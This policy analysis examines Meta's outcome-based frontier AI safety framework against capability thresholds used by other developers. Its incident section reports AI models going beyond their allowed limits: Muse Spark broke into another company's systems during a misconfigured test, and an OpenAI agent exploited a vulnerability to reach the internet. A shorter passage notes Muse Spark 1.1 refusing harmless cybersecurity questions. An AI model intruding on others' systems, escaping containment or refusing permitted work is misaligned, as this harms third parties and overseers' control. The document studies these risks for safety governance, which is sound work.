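When Meta rates a model's risk as moderate because the model did badly on tests, Meta relies on two inferences. The first is that a model that lacks an essential ability cannot contribute much to the scenario. The second is that a model that cannot contribute much to any listed scenario cannot contribute much to the catastrophic outcome.

The second inference holds only if the listed scenarios cover every route to the outcome. For example, a model that cannot keep up a months-long investment scam might still be very good at cloning relatives' voices to ask for money.

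Meta no longer claims that each scenario is essential, which makes it clearer how much a moderate rating depends on its list of scenarios being complete. Its April report describes the chemical and biological scenarios as possible "independent causal paths". One dangerous path is therefore enough to raise the rating, but nobody tests a path that is not on the list. Loss of control is a partial exception, because its scenarios concern breakdowns that many, but not all, paths share.

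The first inference is weaker since Meta changed its main test. A model that lacks an essential ability cannot carry out a scenario alone, but it can still contribute substantially if a person supplies the missing part. Muse Spark could not complete a full network attack, yet it solved 19 of 27 isolated attack tasks at least once in 20 tries. Meta says reliable help with single stages may be valuable to attackers who can manage the rest. Irregular likewise says the model may offer "targeted assistance to a skilled operator".

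Meta may still have been right to rate Muse Spark moderate, because a model that solves a task once in 20 tries does not provide reliable help. But the model's failure to complete a full attack is not enough to show that the rating is right, and Meta's test of whether a model can automate a single bottleneck is a better way to check it.

### What outsiders can check

Meta withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a test measures the right thing. They can for the scam scenario, because Meta has published more about it. The main published test is a text conversation in which the model tries to persuade a sceptical simulated victim to click on a link or install something. An analysis of how scams work, which Meta commissioned from the test's designer, Charlemagne Labs, found larger opportunities for AI elsewhere, for example in automated hacking and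 reconnaissance. The conversation test also doesn't cover the framework's examples of enabling capabilities for this scenario, which are moving money through chains of accounts and running tens of thousands of fake profiles.

Its scores are also hard to compare over time. Muse Spark scored 57.3 out of 100 in April and Muse Spark 1.1 scored 5.1 in July, on what Meta describes as the same 852 scenarios. The July account of the test does not explain the drop. A generally more capable model seems unlikely to have become so much worse at persuasion, so Meta may have changed how it ran or scored the test.

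Meta withholds detail for security, because a list of the steps that hold back a weapons programme, with notes on which ones AI can solve, would help the people Meta wants to stop. It ran the biological tasks on isolated computers for the same reason. Security is a good reason to keep those tasks secret, but a weaker one for not publishing pass marks. Meta gives a figure for simple cyber challenges without revealing how to attack anyone. It could do the same for more of its tests, or let an independent auditor see the rest in confidence.

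Pass marks would still leave room for judgement, because Meta has no fixed set of evaluations and chooses them to suit each model. Some flexibility is necessary, since Meta learns little from a benchmark such as Cybench when a model solves nearly all of it. But a company that can choose both the tests and the weight it gives them has a lot of influence over the result. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level, and either can also approve the model for deployment.

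## Thresholds set by outcomes or by capabilities

Most developers base their thresholds on whether a model has a dangerous ability. Meta bases its thresholds on whether the model would help bring about a listed catastrophe, and it has argued that this approach is better. The two approaches are more similar than Meta's argument suggests, but they can give different results when a model has a worrying ability and nobody has identified how it could lead to a disaster.

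### One case under three kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes outcome-based thresholds as a possible link between limits on what a model can do and limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template for a limit on risk, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. American aviation already has a limit of this kind. The probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from safely continuing its flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight.

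Suppose a small group with basic scientific training wants to produce a known biological agent, and a developer must decide whether its new model needs safeguards before release.

| Threshold | The developer must act if | What it needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-based | The model can give such people significant help with the work | How good the model's help is |
| Outcome-based | The model could contribute substantially to a scenario in which such a group obtains a weapon | The same, and whether the help matters on a plausible route to the weapon |
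| Risk | The model raises the yearly chance of a successful attack by more than 0.1 percentage points (an invented limit) | All of this, and how often such groups try and succeed |

The third row is the hardest to apply. Suppose, with more invented figures, that two groups attempt an attack each year and the model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.6%. The yearly chance of an attack then rises by about one percentage point, ten times the limit. If only one group tries once every ten years, the rise is 0.05 points and the model passes. The model is equally capable in both cases, but the result depends on how often groups attempt an attack, which nobody knows well.

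For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, but use risk thresholds to help set them. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then map the pathways to harm, work out how capable a model would have to be to exceed that risk, and set its capability threshold there. They argue that stating a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to justify accepting more risk later, but warn that a numerical limit also gives it an incentive to produce low risk estimates. They think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set the limit.

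Threat scenarios belong to the middle step of this procedure, where the company maps pathways to harm. Meta carries out that step without the first one. It maps pathways to a biological weapon but has never published how large an increase in the chance of an attack it would accept.

Capability-based and outcome-based thresholds can also lead to different conclusions when a threat requires things that a model cannot supply. The group in the example needs a laboratory and materials as well as advice. Meta may take such barriers into account when it assesses a model. The Frontier Model Forum accepts in its biosafety brief that information alone may not overcome these barriers, so it recommends using the common capability threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards.

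### The thresholds other developers use

METR found that most developers' policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum collected the biological ones in May 2025. OpenAI's "high" level applied to a model that could give novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. Google DeepMind's threshold was a model that could substantially increase the ability of an actor with few resources to cause mass casualties, by helping them follow dual-use scientific protocols. Anthropic's first threshold was a model that could significantly help people with a basic science background obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, beyond what was online in 2023.

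Each of the three companies named a kind of person and a kind of harm rather than setting a limit on biological knowledge as such. Meta would also include both in a threat scenario.

### Do outcomes last longer than capabilities?

Meta's first argument for its approach is that thresholds based on disasters should need less rewriting, because the disasters people want to prevent stay much the same while capabilities change as the technology develops.

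Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion does not follow. Meta tests a model against scenarios, enabling capabilities and pass marks, all of which depend on what models and attackers can currently do. So the tests that decide a model's rating may go out of date within a year, even if the aim of preventing a disaster lasts for decades.

The record so far gives limited support to Meta's position. Within fourteen months, Meta had reworded all three cyber outcomes and added loss of control as a new domain. The original Cyber 1 outcome, the "automated end-to-end compromise" of a well-protected corporate network, describes something a model can do and would read as a capability threshold without its heading.

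Comparing Meta's framework with its rivals' doesn't show that either kind of threshold lasts longer. The outcomes Meta rewrote included the one it had written as a capability, while it kept the outcome about novel biological weapons word for word, as the durability argument would predict. But fourteen months is a short time to test that argument, and Meta has not said that technical progress was the reason for the rewording. Meta's rivals also changed their lists. By June 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all published second-generation frameworks and revised the risks they covered.

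Meta warned in both versions of its framework that it might remove outcomes or add new ones, including in new domains, "potentially as a result of novel model capabilities". Changing the list was therefore consistent with the framework, but the caveat concedes much of the argument for setting thresholds by outcomes. If a new capability can create a new outcome, Meta has to keep revising its outcomes as the technology changes, which is the problem it hoped to avoid. In 2025 Meta claimed only that its thresholds would be "somewhat durable". The 2026 text drops "somewhat", although the list had just changed.

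The new loss-of-control domain also relies heavily on capabilities. One of Meta's initial checks is whether a model can complete software engineering tasks on its own that would take a professional two hours or more. If a model passes none of the initial checks, Meta rates its loss-of-control risk moderate or lower. In this domain, where outcomes are hardest to name, Meta starts from breakdowns in control and screens for the abilities that might cause them.

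### Dual use and priorities

Meta's second argument is that a dual-use ability should count as a risk only when it could enable harm. This is a reasonable objection to a threshold based on skill in biology, for example, but it is weaker against the thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which already specify harmful uses. Meta acknowledged in 2025 that some developers' thresholds came with examples of how people could turn the capabilities into weapons.

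A false alarm may also do less harm than Meta implies, because a developer that crosses a capability threshold can often add safeguards and release the model anyway. Safeguards can make a model less useful, as when Muse Spark 1.1 refused harmless cybersecurity questions. A false alarm does the most harm to a company that wants to publish a model's weights, because users can then remove many of the safeguards, and the company might therefore be unable to release the model at all. Meta said in its 2025 framework that it intended to keep releasing models openly, so it had more reason than most developers to worry about false alarms.

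The Frontier Model Forum partly supports Meta's position, saying that capability thresholds used alone may miss how people would use a system after deployment. A capable model available only to a few vetted researchers is less dangerous than the same model on an open website. But developers that use capability thresholds can also account for this by examining the planned deployment once a model reaches the threshold.

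Meta's third argument is that starting with the worst outcomes helps a company set priorities. People can imagine a very large number of risks from any given capability, but a company has limited time for testing, and this approach lets it concentrate on the routes that lead to those outcomes. In 2025 Meta judged cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons to be the most urgent risks, and said focusing on them was better than spreading its efforts over "a wide range of theoretical risks".

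This is the most practical of the three arguments, and it is right that a list of capabilities does not by itself show which ones matter most. But a company that works only backwards from known disasters will tend to find the disasters it already had in mind. The Frontier Model Forum's report on risk taxonomy says that analysts can begin with a possible catastrophe or with a model's capabilities, and that effective threat modelling typically does both. For example, a team that begins with a model's ability to write and run code might ask what happens if the model attacks a system without instructions, a question that a team starting from organised crime may never reach.

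Meta's first ranking had a gap of this kind. It omitted dangerous autonomous behaviour, which the Forum listed four months later as one of three domains on which developers were reaching a consensus. In 2025 Meta mentioned automated AI research only as something that might strengthen a model's other capabilities. In 2026 it gave automated AI research as an example of an enabling capability for loss of control. Meta's approach allowed it to correct the omission, but had not led it to identify the risk in time for the first ranking.

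### Harm by a path nobody listed

The Center for AI Policy had pointed out this gap within days of the first framework, objecting that Meta covered only misuse. The 2026 list partly addresses the objection, but an incident four months later showed how much it still leaves out.

On 5 August 2026, Meta confirmed that one of its models, Muse Spark, had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, reported for CNN that Meta blamed Irregular, the security company that ran the test, saying it had misconfigured the test and inadvertently given the model internet access. Meta said the model then exploited a vulnerability in the other company's systems. Irregular said that the incident did not involve an escape from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) or "a sophisticated cyber action". Meta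 promised a full account after investigating.

The incident shows a route to harm that Meta's list barely covers. It does not show that Meta let a catastrophic model through, because nothing in these reports comes close to a catastrophe. The reports mention no criminal who asked for the attack. The list's two loss-of-control outcomes concern evaluating and monitoring AI, and neither describes what happened. The closest match is the loss of the ability to contain AI, which Meta lists only as an emerging risk that needs more research. The match is imperfect because Meta describes an AI that bypasses an organisation's boundaries, whereas here the testers had left the boundary open.

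The test was also part of the route, because Meta deliberately tests models without their usual safeguards. In a letter about the incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked how Meta contains the models it tests, how it detects unusual behaviour in real time, and how it authorises weaker safeguards during evaluations. A threshold for releasing models does little to settle these questions about the safety of Meta's testing.

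Capability thresholds would not have prevented the incident either. Anthropic, which uses them, had disclosed the same kind of configuration error a week earlier. OpenAI's case was more serious in one respect, because its agent had exploited an unknown vulnerability to reach the internet, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. But a capability threshold has an advantage when nobody has foreseen how the harm would come about. The ability to break into real systems is dangerous whether a criminal, a careless tester or the model itself starts the attack, so a developer that responds to the ability doesn't have to guess which of them it will be.

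Meta had already given Muse Spark 1.1 a high cybersecurity rating in July, as a precaution. The main safeguards it described were refusals and monitoring to stop outside users from misusing the model, which is only one way the model's cybersecurity abilities could cause harm.

Meta admits in a footnote to the 2026 framework that there is always a potential for "unknown unknowns". Any developer would have to admit this, since a list of dangerous capabilities can have gaps as well. But Meta gives no clear rule for handling such risks. A model that could not contribute substantially to any listed scenario gets the lowest rating, however little anyone knows about its other effects. The definition of the critical level mentions new catastrophic risks that Meta cannot adequately measure or limit, but only in a clause about models that would uniquely enable a threat scenario. The definition therefore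 doesn't seem to cover a risk that has no scenario.

Meta has promised to update a model's safety report promptly after a "major incident", and to revise its framework when it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. Meta doesn't define "major incident", so it can decide for itself whether the August breach was one.

### How far the approaches have converged

In its biosafety brief, the Frontier Model Forum concludes that developers' biological thresholds are "slight variations" on a single one. Companies that start from outcomes and those that start from capabilities both ask whether a model can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum represents the companies it compares and may want to present them as agreeing, but it also quotes their thresholds,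 which are clearly similar.

Meta's later Muse Spark 1.1 report defines the high level by whether a model has capabilities that could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. This is nearly the same test as a capability threshold that names an actor and a harm.

The Forum's risk taxonomy report explains how the approaches can work in sequence. A developer first asks whether a model has a dangerous enabling capability. If it does, the developer asks whether the model would still be too dangerous with safeguards in its planned setting. In June 2025 the Forum placed Meta's risk levels at the second stage, because Meta assigned them according to what a model might enable in that setting. Since April 2026, Meta's procedure has looked more like other developers', because Meta now assigns the levels before it applies safeguards and then assesses the remaining risk separately.

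Rivals' models complicate both approaches. By June 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all allowed themselves to adjust their safeguards if another developer went ahead without similar ones. OpenAI had to announce any such adjustment publicly and confirm that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The existence of an equally capable rival model, which made Meta's "uniquely enable" test awkward, can therefore also affect how much protection a company decides to add under a capability threshold.

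The companies converge most in biology, but even there they use different baselines. OpenAI and Anthropic compared their models with the resources available in a fixed year, so their baseline does not rise over time as it does in Meta's uplift studies. The choice of baseline may change a model's rating more than the choice between outcome and capability thresholds.

### Who has to show the path to harm

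Anthropic's 2025 threshold and Meta's 2026 list of outcomes still differ in what they cover. Suppose a model could give a science graduate much better help with building a nuclear weapon than anything online in 2023. This would be enough to require stronger safeguards under Anthropic's threshold, which covered nuclear weapons, but it would not affect the model's rating under Meta's list, which includes no nuclear outcome.

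Meta may well be right that access to materials is the stronger bottleneck, but the important difference between the two approaches is who has to make the case. With a capability threshold, the developer traces the path to harm once, when it writes the threshold, and must then act on any model that has the capability. Anyone who wants to skip the safeguards has to show that something else blocks the path. Under Meta's approach, no action is due until somebody shows a path from the capability to harm.

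Meta has taken back much of this burden, as its precautionary ratings of the Muse Spark models show, but only for scenarios already on its list. Meta decides which scenarios to add, and one of its criteria is that testers must be able to simulate the route.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) combines the two approaches. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to first develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, to help them decide what to measure. They also agree to set measurable tiers for each risk, based on model capabilities, to help them decide when the risk has become unacceptable. They may add other measures, such as estimates of the risk itself.

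The Code also names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A signatory must therefore include nuclear weapons in its assessment even if it doubts that a model would make much difference. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code.
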